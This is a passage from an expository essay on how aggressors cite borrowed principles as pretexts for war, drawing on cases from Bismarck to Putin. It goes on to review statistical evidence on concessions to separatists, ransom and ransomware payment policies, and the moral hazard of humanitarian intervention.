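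Nobody in these experiments could defend a selfish choice by quoting a principle that another player had announced. A promise-breaker in Santa Barbara kept the money without having to persuade an audience that A's own values required it. An experimenter could add that option by having one player announce a rule for when taking money from others is fair, then letting a different player cite it to a paying audience. The experimenter could then count how many people took the money only because they could cite the rule as a justification.

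## Historical cases of principles borrowed by aggressors

Historians cannot test whether an aggressor would have attacked without a principle to cite, but they can sometimes read what its opponents said to each other in private while deciding whether to resist. In *When Right Makes Might*, Goddard (2018) uses such records to argue that established powers judge a rising state partly by the reasons it gives for expanding. If an invader can present its war as applying accepted rules, other governments may think its aims are limited. They may also find it hard to object, because opposing a principle they had endorsed would make them look hypocritical.

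Goddard expects this to work best when the invader can appeal to several audiences at once and when those audiences fear the international order they favour is collapsing.

### Bismarck and the Danish duchies

In 1863 the king of Denmark ruled the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein, where many people spoke German. Prussia's chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, wanted to take them. Prussian troops had invaded in 1848, but that attempt failed when Britain and Russia threatened to intervene. This time the British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, warned in Parliament that Denmark would not fight alone if attacked.

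Palmerston based his case on the Treaty of London of 1852, which protected the Danish monarchy. Bismarck cited the same treaty, saying that Denmark had broken its terms by changing how it governed the duchies, and that Prussia and its ally Austria would uphold the treaty. Palmerston and his foreign secretary had to admit that it bound Denmark too, and the cabinet refused to send the fleet.

Bismarck talked about nationality when dealing with Napoleon III of France. The emperor had declared that Europe's treaties of 1815 no longer existed and that borders should follow the wishes of peoples, and he had fought Austria on Italy's behalf, so he could hardly help keep Germans under a Danish king. French diplomats hinted that France might stay quiet in exchange for land on the Rhine. The Prussians replied that taking German land would contradict the emperor's own policy. Prussia and Austria invaded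 in early 1864, and no great power stopped them.

Goddard points out that Britain was also divided in 1848 but still confronted Prussia. The comparison is useful but inexact, because Britain had since fought Russia in the Crimean War and was less likely to get Russian help. Bismarck's complaint about the treaty was also partly true, which made it harder to answer than a plain lie.

### Hitler and self-determination

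After the First World War, the victors endorsed national self-determination, the principle that peoples should choose the state they live in. But their peace settlement left millions of Germans outside Germany. Between 1935 and 1938, Hitler announced German rearmament, sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland and annexed Austria. He then demanded the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia with about three million German speakers.

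Hitler defended his moves in the Rhineland and the Sudetenland with the victors' own principles. Goddard counted the reasons that German leaders gave in speeches and diplomatic messages. For the Rhineland, about 43 percent of the reasons concerned Germany's equality with other states and 20 percent concerned self-determination. In the Sudeten crisis, 67 percent concerned self-determination. Hitler also said that annexing foreign peoples would weaken Germany, which suggested that his demands had a limit.

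In May 1935 the Foreign Office analysed one of Hitler's speeches on rearmament. Ralph Wigram, an official who wanted to resist Hitler and favoured building up British forces, thought the speech a clever distortion. But he expected it to appeal strongly to the English public and to "weaken the case that can be made for defence against Germany". When Winston Churchill called for British rearmament, he took care to say that he also trusted the League of Nations. *The Times* still accused him of returning to the power politics of before 1914.

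In September 1938 Hitler proposed a plebiscite to settle the Sudetenland's future. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told his cabinet that a democracy like Britain could not say it would go to war to prevent a vote. He also said that much depended on whether Hitler really wanted racial unity rather than the domination of Europe. Britain and France agreed at Munich at the end of the month to give him the region.

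Many historians date the end of appeasement to March 1939, when German troops occupied Prague and Hitler could no longer claim to be uniting Germans. Goddard thinks British opinion had already changed by then. Hitler's demands had hardly changed, but in a propaganda campaign that began with his speech at Saarbrücken on 9 October 1938, he almost stopped appealing to equality and self-determination. Those arguments made up less than 3 percent of the reasons Goddard counted, while about 90 percent concerned the threat from Britain and France or Germany's need for living space.

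British policy changed in the same months. On 3 October Chamberlain still hoped for talks to end the arms race. On 7 November the cabinet agreed to widen and speed up the rearmament programme, and by January it was planning to send a much larger army to France in case of war. Officials had earlier been willing to discuss returning colonies or giving up Danzig. Now they ruled out returning colonies and regarded a German move into Danzig as a reason to fight. Some officials grew more hopeful again when German speeches briefly became milder in December.

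Hitler may have dropped the language of self-determination because it had worked too well. Most Germans were pleased to have gained the Sudetenland without a war, and central bank officials wanted to cut military spending to prevent inflation. Goddard argues that Hitler needed a new reason to keep the country mobilised.

### Military weakness and buying time

Other scholars explain appeasement without giving much weight to Hitler's arguments. Britain was recovering from an economic depression, had a small army, and overestimated the threat from German bombers. On this view, ministers knew they would probably have to fight and gave way to gain time.

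Goddard replies that Chamberlain's cabinet made poor use of the time. Before Munich, it limited rearmament and avoided alliances so as not to alarm Germany. Britain also didn't wait until it was stronger to change course. Its position was probably worse after Munich, because Germany had gained the Sudetenland and Czechoslovakia was no longer a useful ally. Yet ministers who had worried constantly about the cost of rearming now seldom mentioned it.

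She also uses an episode from the week before Munich, when Chamberlain returned from meeting Hitler at Godesberg with harsher terms. Most of the cabinet was briefly ready to reject them, even if that meant war. The military balance had not changed in those few days, so military weakness cannot explain the shift. However, Hitler had changed his terms as well as his language. He now wanted to occupy the Sudetenland almost at once, before any vote, and ministers might have objected to that however he had justified it.

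These arguments suggest that weakness was not the whole explanation, but it probably still mattered. Britain's radar and fighter defences were improving, and a government that feared bombing above all might have cared more about those than about the overall balance. Weakness also affects what people want to believe. A minister who thinks his country cannot fight will be relieved if his opponent has a fair grievance, so a cabinet paper that praises self-determination fits both explanations. Wigram's note is better evidence, because he wanted Britain to rearm and was complaining that Hitler's argument would hinder that.

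The documents from after Munich are less useful for telling the explanations apart, because several things happened within a few weeks. On 9 and 10 November, Nazis attacked Jews and burned synagogues across Germany, which horrified many people in Britain. In January, British intelligence passed on false reports that Germany was about to attack the Netherlands, which made an army for the continent seem more urgent. The November attacks cannot explain the cabinet's decision on rearmament, which came two days earlier. But the September crisis had nearly led to war and had shown ministers the gaps in Britain's defences, so they would have had reason to fill those gaps even if Hitler had gone on talking about self-determination.

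The papers show that Hitler's use of a principle Britain accepted weakened the people in Britain who wanted to resist him. In the invasion game's terms, this lowered Arland's payoff from resisting. The papers cannot show that Britain would otherwise have fought in 1936 or 1938.

### Kosovo in Russian speeches

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, a province of Serbia. The UN Security Council had not approved the war. Goodman notes that two NATO members, Germany and Belgium, worried about setting a precedent. When Kosovo declared independence in February 2008, the United States and most members of the European Union recognised it but insisted that it was a special case.

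At a press conference in January 2006, Vladimir Putin asked why Abkhazia and South Ossetia should not be independent if Kosovo could be. Both regions had broken away from Georgia in the early 1990s and depended on Russia. In August 2008 Georgian forces attacked South Ossetia's capital, and Russia invaded Georgia. President Dmitry Medvedev accused Georgia of genocide and recognised both regions as states. He wrote in the *Financial Times* that, after Kosovo, nobody could tell the Abkhaz and the Ossetians that what was good for Kosovo's Albanians was not good for them.

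Putin used the Kosovo precedent most fully on 18 March 2014, in his speech announcing Russia's annexation of Crimea from Ukraine. He said that Western governments had created the precedent "with their own hands". He quoted a 2010 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice found that international law does not prohibit declarations of independence. He also quoted a submission to the court in which the United States argued that such a declaration may break a country's own law without breaking international law.

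Kosovo was a poor comparison for Crimea, although the statements Russia quoted about it were real. The International Court of Justice had not decided whether Kosovo had a right to secede. Kosovo had spent almost nine years under UN administration before it declared independence, and no neighbour annexed it. Russia annexed Crimea less than three weeks after Russian soldiers seized the regional parliament.

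In his speech on the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Putin began a list of Western wars with the bombing of Belgrade, then named Iraq, Libya and Syria. He used the bombing as evidence of Western hypocrisy rather than as a precedent for the invasion. His legal case was self-defence under the UN Charter, and he cited requests for help from two breakaway regions of Ukraine that he had recognised three days earlier. He also accused Ukraine of genocide. In April, when the UN secretary-general visited Moscow, Putin went back to the International Court of Justice's opinion on Kosovo to defend his recognition of the two regions.

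### Whether the precedent changed Russia's choices

The best evidence that Kosovo affected Russia's actions comes from 2008. Russia had supported Abkhazia and South Ossetia for more than fifteen years without recognising them, then recognised both six months after Kosovo declared independence. But NATO had promised in April that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members, which gave Russia another reason to act that year. Russia also recognised the two regions more than two weeks after it began its invasion of Georgia. Kosovo may therefore help explain the recognition, but this is not evidence that it led Russia to invade.

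There are stronger reasons to think that the Kosovo precedent mainly changed how Russia worded its justification. Russian troops had intervened for separatists in Moldova in 1992, before that precedent existed. Russia then fought two wars to stop Chechnya from seceding. It still does not recognise Kosovo, so Putin was citing a rule that his own government rejected. He could answer that he was only asking for consistency, but an opportunist could give the same answer. He also had other arguments for taking Crimea, including its history, the safety of Russian speakers and an appeal from Ukraine's deposed president, so losing the Kosovo argument would probably not have stopped him.

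The wording may still have been useful to Russia. In March 2014 the UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to declare Crimea's referendum invalid. Some governments may have found it easier to abstain because Western states had supported secession elsewhere. Western diplomats had to keep explaining why Kosovo was different, as Arland would have to explain why its declaration did not cover Bermark.

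Historians can read the British cabinet's papers from 1938, but the Russian government's papers on Georgia and Ukraine remain closed. Until they are opened, arguments about Russia's motives depend on timing and public statements, and it is hard to tell from a speech whether the speaker would have acted without the justification it gave.

### How the United States exposed pretexts before the 2022 invasion

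What had happened in Kosovo was well known, so the dispute was about what it implied. Other parts of Russia's case depended on false claims, which governments could hope to expose. Gurantz (2024), in *Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine*, uses *counterjustification* to mean denying an opponent a pretext for war, and studies how the United States attempted this between the autumn of 2021 and the invasion.

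He finds that Russia used three common tactics. It exaggerated the threat from Ukraine, tried to provoke or stage incidents, and made demands that it probably expected others to reject, including that NATO admit no more members.

American officials answered by publishing intelligence. In early December 2021 they said that Russia was planning an offensive with 175,000 troops, and released satellite photographs of the build-up. In January they accused Russia of sending saboteurs into eastern Ukraine to stage an incident. In February they said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack. Warning people in advance works better than denying a story afterwards, because if an incident then happens as predicted, the prediction is evidence that somebody planned it.

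The United States also tried to avoid giving Russia a real incident to complain about. President Biden ruled out sending troops to Ukraine, and American officials asked the Ukrainians to show restraint along the border. The United States offered to discuss missiles and military exercises, though it would not give Russia a veto over who joined NATO.

This did not prevent the invasion, but it seems to have helped persuade allies, some of whom doubted American warnings because of the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003. American officials described a classified briefing at NATO headquarters in November as a turning point. Governments in Europe and the United States dismissed the separatists' last-minute reports of Ukrainian attacks. But the invasion might have united these governments anyway, as Gurantz acknowledges, and many countries elsewhere kept normal relations with Russia.

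His strongest evidence is that even prominent critics of American support for Ukraine, such as the political scientist John Mearsheimer, accept that Putin started the war. But critics might have conceded this without any disclosures, since a large army had crossed the border in full view. Disclosures would probably matter more after a small or confusing clash.

This approach also has drawbacks. Publishing intelligence can reveal how a government obtained it, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that the constant warnings could cause panic and damage the economy. Military restraint left Ukraine with fewer weapons than it might have had. Gurantz expects future aggressors to adapt, perhaps by seizing on unpredictable accidents. Exposure also has no effect on an argument like the one about Kosovo, where the audience already knows the facts.

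### Justifications from 2025 and 2026

The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in 2026. One justification for the 2026 war was that it would free Iranians from an oppressive government. Dorf on Law's *Humanitarian Intervention* (2026) accepts, as Kamm did in the case of Weden, that a war can be justified even if its leaders have other motives. But those motives usually affect how they fight. President Trump at first suggested that unarmed Iranians should take shelter during the war and then rise up against what was left of the regime, an idea the article calls "fantastical".

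There is no clear evidence yet that another government has cited either attack to defend its own war. It may be too early to expect any, because Russia invaded Georgia nine years after NATO bombed Yugoslavia.

### Goodman's argument that a legal right could reduce wars of pretext

These cases seem to support Vattel's fear that a right of rescue would give ambitious rulers pretexts. Goodman, however, argues that legalising unauthorised humanitarian intervention could discourage wars with hidden motives, because a government that gives a humanitarian reason may be held to it.

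Goodman draws on research that treats war as the last stage of a dispute, during which public argument can change what people want and who has influence. The usual worry assumes instead that leaders decide on war first and then choose an excuse. Suppose rescue is legal and Bermark, which wants Corvia's province, says it only wants to protect the demonstrators. Its ministers now have to talk about police violence, which helps nationalists less than talk of lost land would. Officials and voters who care about the demonstrators gain influence, and some ministers may come to believe the reason they gave. If Corvia withdraws its police, Bermark's own supporters may ask why it still needs to invade.

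His main evidence comes from disputes between 1816 and 1992 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Researchers classified them by what the challenger had openly demanded beforehand. The table shows the probability of war that John Vasquez and Marie Henehan found for each kind of dispute.

| States in the dispute | Territory | Who governs | Foreign policy | All disputes |
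|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two major powers | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| A major and a minor power | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Two minor powers | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A humanitarian demand is more like a demand about who governs a country than a demand for land. If a legal right of rescue led ambitious governments to make humanitarian demands instead of territorial ones, fewer of their disputes might end in war.

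Suppose major powers would otherwise have 100 territorial disputes with minor powers, and about 48 would lead to war. If half became disputes about government and led to war only as often as others of that kind, there would be about 30 wars. The new right could then create roughly 145 extra disputes about government before it cancelled the gain. But if the states still wanted land as much as before, the new wording might make no difference. There would then still be about 48 wars, plus any that came from the extra disputes.

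The table cannot show which of these would happen. Governments that openly demanded territory probably wanted it more than those that demanded something else, so the demand may not have caused the difference. The data also had no separate category for humanitarian disputes. Researchers classified Kosovo mainly as a dispute over foreign policy, perhaps because NATO governments had talked about regional stability and the credibility of the alliance. Goodman calls his inferences speculative and asks others to test them.

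### Hitler as a test of Goodman's argument

Opponents of a right to intervene often cite Hitler's claims about Germans in Czechoslovakia. Goodman notes that Hitler also used these claims to win support at home, but warns that a dictatorship may be a poor guide because the constraints he describes could differ between kinds of government.

Events after Munich partly support him. Hitler had said he wanted self-determination for the Sudeten Germans, and the agreement gave him their territory. Gurantz points out that Hitler then delayed invading Czechoslovakia because he had lost his excuse. So even a dictator's stated reason restrained him somewhat. But the restraint lasted less than six months, and Czechoslovakia had to give up the Sudetenland to get it.

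After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia ten demands. Serbia accepted nine, and Austria-Hungary declared war anyway.

### Other objections to Goodman

The lawyer Jane Stromseth, whom Goodman cites, doubts that a written rule with strict criteria for intervention would prevent abuse. She thinks states determined to fight would have one more theory to cite. Most governments seem to share this kind of worry. In roughly the five years before Goodman's article, more than 133 states, with about 80 percent of the world's population, had rejected a legal right to intervene without the Security Council's approval, so nobody has been able to observe the effects of such a right.

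A war can also be harder to end when a government is held to the moral reason it gave for fighting. According to Jack Snyder, whose research Goodman uses, Palmerston could tell his own rhetoric from reality, but many of his supporters could not. He sometimes felt obliged to act on that rhetoric, and he urged British peace negotiators not to make concessions. If Bermark's voters came to believe that they were saving Corvians from monsters, they might refuse a compromise that their cynical ministers would have accepted.

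DAWN, a group that campaigns for human rights in the Middle East, warns against relying on governments' official reasons. Because unauthorised rescue is widely considered illegal, a sincere rescuer has good reason to claim self-defence instead. When the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, it expressly declined to claim a right of humanitarian intervention, even though the invasion may have helped people there. Past disputes are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the law allowed rescue. Sincere rescuers would then be more likely to state their real reason, but more impostors would also claim to be rescuing people.

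After American missile strikes on Syria in April 2017, Koh asked in *Humanitarian Intervention* whether the world could live with states regularly intervening without a formal legal justification. The present arrangement also has a weakness, because a government that never has to state a legal reason for a rescue is harder to hold to one. Goodman is more persuasive on this point, though his proposal would help only if courts, allies or voters were willing to enforce the stated reason.

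### What chosen cases can prove

Historians write about Bismarck and Hitler because their wars changed Europe, so these cases cannot show how often borrowing a principle works. Aggressors who tried it and failed get less attention, and a ruler who gave up an attack because he had no good excuse may have left no record at all. Respected principles would matter more than the famous cases suggest if such rulers were common, and less if most aggressors would have attacked however weak their excuse.

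Though only a single case, Wigram's note is enough to refute the claim that borrowed principles are always empty words, because it shows an official expecting one to make resistance harder. It does not show whether Hitler would have held back without the principle, which would require evidence from the aggressor's side.

Comparisons within a case are more informative than the case alone. Prussia wanted the same duchies in 1848 and 1864, and Hitler wanted much the same territory before and after Munich. In both comparisons, though, Goddard knew the outcome when she chose and interpreted the evidence, and other circumstances changed along with the language. The most useful evidence would be an aggressor's own papers showing that it abandoned an attack because it had no principle to cite. Hitler's delay after Munich comes closest, but it lasted only until he occupied Prague in mid-March 1939.

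## Statistical records of concessions, rescue promises and shared rules of war

To avoid relying on a few chosen cases, political scientists have compiled records of every separatist movement, kidnapping or war they can find, and compared governments that conceded or made pledges with those that did not.

These comparisons would be easier to interpret if somebody had assigned the pledges at random, as Tomz assigned his survey versions. In practice, governments that expect to keep a pledge are more likely to make it, which creates a *selection effect*. Suppose that 60 of 100 governments would treat prisoners of war decently with or without a treaty, and 40 would not. If 54 of the 60 sign a treaty and only 8 of the 40 do, then 87 percent of signatories treat prisoners decently, compared with 16 percent of the others, although the treaty has changed no government's conduct. Selection can also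 hide a real influence, because a list of disputes omits any challenge that a government's reputation deterred.

### Whether governments with more possible challengers concede less

Walter (2006), in *Building Reputation*, used separatist movements between 1956 and 2002 to test the chain-store model's prediction about the number of challengers. She rated the most that each government ever conceded to a movement on a four-step scale: nothing, reforms such as language rights, territorial autonomy, and independence. She used the number of ethnic groups in the country as a proxy for the number of future challengers, since any group might one day demand self-rule. Governments conceded significantly less where there were more groups, and where the land those groups might claim was worth more.

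Walter uses Indonesia as a leading example in her later book, *Reputation and Civil War*. She argues that its government fought in East Timor and Aceh to deter its other minorities from trying to secede, rather than to keep those two territories.

The statistical result has not held up well. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, identified 464 self-determination movements between 1945 and 2012, while Walter's main estimate rested on 86. The lists available to her left out many peaceful movements, especially in rich democracies, and governments may well treat peaceful movements differently from armed ones.

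Sambanis and colleagues also disagreed with Walter about what governments had conceded. For 51 movements in both data sets, Walter recorded no concession in 59 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for Sambanis and colleagues. India had given the Nagas and the Tripuris their own states, and Eritrea had become independent, yet Walter recorded all three as receiving nothing. Part of the gap arises because Sambanis and colleagues also counted promises that governments only partly kept. Under a stricter rule, their figure rose to only 16 percent.

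The table shows how the main estimate changed. A negative number means that governments with more ethnic groups conceded less, as Walter's theory predicts.

| Data | Movements | Estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's original data | 86 | −0.10 (0.05) |
| Same model, with concessions recoded where possible | 86 | −0.04 (0.04) |
| Same, under the stricter rule | 86 | −0.01 (0.04) |
| New random sample | 101 | 0.02 (0.03) |
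| New random sample, under the stricter rule | 101 | 0.08 (0.03) |

Researchers usually treat an estimate as different from zero only if it is about twice its standard error. Walter's estimate barely met that standard, and it depended on India, which had the most ethnic groups of any country in her sample and accounted for almost a tenth of the cases. In the last row, the estimate is significant in the opposite direction.

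Both sides relied on a crude measure, though, since a country can have forty ethnic groups of which only one wants to govern itself. Sambanis and colleagues suggest a narrower version of the reputation theory, in which governments worry about precedent only when the next challenger resembles the present one. Independence for Puerto Rico, which is not a state, would be little evidence of how the United States would respond to Texas. Corvia's ministers hoped to limit the precedent in a similar way when they restricted self-rule to regions conquered after 1950. The updated data, *SDM 2.0*, cover 502 movements up to 2020 and record what each one demanded, so researchers could now test this idea more directly.

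### Whether one concession leads to another rebellion

Walter also found that governments that refused one challenger were significantly less likely to face a second or third. Forsberg's *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?* (2013) examined territorial concessions worldwide between 1989 and 2004 and found no sign that they led to new separatist conflicts in the same country or across borders.

Bormann and Savun offer a possible explanation for the disagreement in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*. They followed 723 ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013 and asked how a group's chance of starting a territorial war changed after it saw another group win autonomy. They found an increase only when the government had made the concession after fighting, and only for groups that had neither autonomy nor a share in the central government. For those groups, the chance rose by more than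 2.5 percentage points in the first year, and the effect had almost disappeared after ten years. Autonomy granted in peacetime had no detectable effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

In the 1950s, India's prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru made concessions on language and territory only to leaders who rejected violence. More groups then asked for autonomy, but they did not take up arms. From the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi negotiated with violent groups, and armed movements spread through the north-east. In 1989, a rebel leader from the Bodo people explained what he had learned from the government's conduct, which was that it negotiated only with groups that showed their force.

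If this is right, Corvia's ministers would do best to grant just claims before anyone fights for them. The worst policy would be to refuse peaceful claimants and then give in to armed ones. But governments often concede after a war because they are too weak to win it, and other groups may rebel because they see that weakness rather than because of the concession. Bormann and Savun control for income, earlier wars and other ongoing wars, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

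### Whether past conduct shapes expectations at all

Some scholars doubt that governments learn much about each other from past behaviour. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that people attribute behaviour to character mainly when they dislike it. A government concludes that an adversary is resolute when it stands firm, but if the adversary backs down, the government attributes this to circumstances and expects firmness next time. An adversary could therefore earn a reputation for resolve but hardly ever one for weakness. Mercer's evidence came from three European crises before the First World War.

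In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied what leaders said in private during the crises of the late 1930s and the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba. He found that they judged whether a threat was credible by looking at the adversary's military power and what it had at stake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over West Berlin and let them pass, but American and British officials still took his threats seriously because Soviet power was growing.

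Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that crises are the wrong place to look for the effects of reputation. If Bermark leaves Arland alone for thirty years because Arland once fought hard, there is no crisis and no record of anyone discussing Arland's reputation. When a crisis does occur, each side already knows the other's history, so they talk about what is new, such as troop movements. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore analyzed statistics on when states challenge each other and found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face military challenges afterwards.

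The two findings are compatible, since reputation could influence who gets challenged while power dominates the discussion once a challenge has begun. The statistical finding has a weakness, because decline may cause a country both to back down and to attract challengers. All three studies concern a reputation for standing firm, so they do not show whether governments learn to trust a state that has kept to a moral principle. That would be harder to test, because a state that breaks a promise often denies that the promise applied.

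### Public refusals to pay ransom

Kidnappers exploit a government's duty to protect its citizens. A policy of refusing to pay ransoms is meant to make kidnapping pointless. The United States has had such a policy since 1973, when terrorists in Khartoum murdered two of its diplomats, and the United Kingdom has one too.

Brandt, George and Sandler estimated how kidnappings respond to concessions in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016). They divided countries into three groups by how often kidnappers of their citizens got what they wanted, and used a model in which the rate of kidnapping could shift at dates the researchers did not choose in advance. Kidnappers' successes led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 percent more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013. Sandler said in *Study says paying terrorist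 kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016) that a government that buys back one hostage can expect to lose roughly one more.

The stated policies poorly predicted what happened. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, gives the share of cases in Brandt and colleagues' data that ended with anyone making a concession.

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
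|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries whose governments reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers of Americans won concessions slightly more often than kidnappers of people whose governments had a reputation for paying. Other governments made some of those concessions, but the United States also broke its own policy against concessions in the 1980s by secretly selling arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. The policy is also narrower than it sounds. An article in War on the Rocks notes that Americans may legally pay kidnappers who are not on the official list of foreign terrorist organisations, and that the FBI reportedly helped one family pay al-Qaeda, which is on the list. Governments that deny paying have also misled people. *Four Myths About Ransoms*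 cites a *New York Times* investigation which found that European governments had helped al-Qaeda and its affiliates earn at least $125 million.

Other researchers find no benefit from refusing. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) lists 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage from 2001 onwards. They included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons, and New America saw no clear link between these numbers and national policies. The numbers are hard to interpret because they should be compared with how many of each country's citizens lived or travelled in dangerous places, and nobody has a good count of that. Adjusting for population gives mixed evidence. Kidnappers took about 0.7 Americans and 2.1 French citizens per million inhabitants, which seems to favour refusal, but the British rate was also about 2.1, and Britain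 refuses to pay.

The two sets of results may also conflict less than they seem. Jenkins thinks kidnappers often seize whichever foreigner is within reach, sometimes without knowing their nationality. In that case, a French ransom would encourage them to kidnap Westerners in general, and a comparison of nationalities would miss the effect. A country that refused to pay while others paid would then protect its citizens very little, because the other countries' ransoms would still put them at risk.

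Part of Brandt and colleagues' estimate may also reflect the strength of the gangs, since a strong gang in a lawless region is more likely both to win a concession and to kidnap again. Latin American cases from 1969 and the 1970s give some support to each side. Brazil's government released 15 prisoners after guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. Uruguay's government refused such demands, but kidnappings continued until it had crushed the guerrillas. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers matters more than any policy on concessions.

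The harm from refusing to pay ransoms is easier to see. Jihadist groups freed 81 percent of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33 percent of British and 25 percent of American hostages. Refusing ransoms explains only part of the difference, since those groups were also at war with the United States and Britain. France tried to become stricter in 2010, and 12 of the 16 deaths of French hostages on New America's list came after that. In June 2013 France joined the other leaders of the G8, a group of large economies, in publicly rejecting ransoms to terrorists, but according to New America it paid Islamic State the following year. The G8 pledge had no inspections or penalties, and each government had to keep it while hostages' families were pleading for help.

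### Bans on ransomware payments

Governments are now trying the same approach against *ransomware*, software that criminals use to lock a victim's computer files and demand money to unlock them. In 2023 about forty governments in the Counter Ransomware Initiative, an international group led by the United States, pledged that their central institutions would not pay.

Britain plans to go further and ban hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms, Martin (2026) reported on 3 December in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*. A legal ban is a stronger commitment device than a statement of policy, because a hospital manager who gives in would be breaking the law. But the government has dropped an earlier plan to make other victims obtain a licence before paying, and will only require them to disclose the payment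 afterwards.

The hope that a ban on ransomware payments will make public bodies less attractive targets is untested, according to the legal website Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting*. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Will you have to report paying a ransom?* warns that criminals may turn to private companies instead. Kidnappers did this in Argentina, where the government refused to make concessions and guerrillas began seizing company executives. They could raise more than $1 million from a single kidnapping, while guerrillas in Uruguay had to rob about 30 banks to get that much. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a time, but Jenkins saw little effect.

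Researchers should at least get better data than they had on kidnapping, because medium and large organisations in Britain will have to report attacks within 72 hours. They will need to count attacks on companies as well as hospitals, because if criminals switch from hospitals to companies, counting only hospital attacks would make the ban look like a success.

### Promises to rescue threatened groups

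A promise to rescue people from massacre might encourage some of them to start wars they cannot win alone. Economists call this *moral hazard*, a term from insurance, where people insured against fire may take less care to prevent it. Alan Kuperman's *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), a study of Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s, makes the best-known case that this happens.

Kuperman interviewed former Bosnian Muslim and Kosovo Albanian leaders to learn why a weak group would provoke a much stronger opponent. He concluded that they had taken the risk because they expected other countries to intervene, rather than because they thought they could win unaided or expected a massacre whatever they did.

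Kosovo is the clearest known example of manufactured conditions for foreign intervention. Hashim Thaçi, a leader of the Kosovo Liberation Army, told the BBC after the war that his group had known its attacks would bring ruthless reprisals against civilians. Dug Gorani, an Albanian negotiator, said that each civilian death made intervention more likely and that the guerrillas understood this. Thaçi had little to gain from admitting that he had knowingly endangered his own people, so his statement is more believable than most politicians' statements about their motives.

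Rebels who knew that reprisals would help them may still have rebelled for other reasons. Years of peaceful resistance had won Kosovo's Albanians very little, and the agreement that ended the Bosnian war in 1995 ignored them. When the Albanian state collapsed in 1997, looters emptied its armouries and guns became cheap in neighbouring Kosovo. In Bosnia, the leaders who chose independence in 1992 had just watched Serb-led forces destroy towns in Croatia, so they had reason to think that staying in Yugoslavia was dangerous too.

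Kuperman's sample also has only two cases, and foreign powers eventually intervened in both. It leaves out groups that wanted to rebel but stayed quiet because they did not expect a rescue, and groups that rebelled without hoping for one. Only 150 of the 464 movements that Sambanis and colleagues identified ever became violent. To measure moral hazard, researchers would need to know what each group believed about its chances of rescue, and nobody has collected that data.

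Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams replied in *On the Limits of Moral Hazard* (2012) that intervention is too rare and unpredictable to work like insurance. In 2005, UN members had endorsed a *responsibility to protect*, the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Bellamy and Williams pointed out that rebellions and mass killings did not become more common as governments came to accept this principle. This is good evidence that the principle has not caused a wave of wars. But the hope of rescue could still have encouraged two or three rebellions while other changes, such as the end of Cold War aid to rebels, kept the total level or reduced it.

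*The Road to Hell?* (2013), by Andrew Kydd and Scott Straus, uses a formal model to analyse how the prospect of intervention affects both sides. It may embolden rebels, but it may also restrain a government considering atrocities. A simpler example with invented numbers shows how the two effects interact. Suppose that a massacre would leave Corvia's rebels 3 points worse off than peace would if nobody intervened, and 7 points better off if Arland rescued them and gave them independence. The rebels will risk a massacre if they put the chance of rescue above 30 percent. Suppose also that Corvia's government, facing a rebellion, would gain 6 points from a massacre if nobody intervened and lose 4 if Arland did. The government will hold back only if it puts the chance of intervention above 60 percent.

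A chance of rescue between 30 and 60 percent is therefore the most dangerous, because it is high enough for the rebels to revolt but too low to deter the government from a massacre. Above 60 percent there may be more rebellions but no massacres. If Arland would stop the killing without giving the rebels independence, a rescue might be worth only 2 to them instead of 7. They would then also need a chance above 60 percent to revolt, and the dangerous range would disappear. Kydd and Straus likewise conclude that moral hazard is less of a problem when the intervener does not favour the rebels.

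The threat of intervention did not restrain the Serbian government enough to prevent killing and expulsion in Kosovo, most of which took place after NATO began bombing. Kosovo later became independent, which may influence other groups for a long time. In *Separatist Wars Partition and World Order*, Fearon argues that people come to see themselves as nations partly in response to what the major powers reward. He is writing about partition after civil wars, but a rescue that ends in a new state gives other groups a similar incentive.

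### Joint and one-sided promises to obey the laws of war

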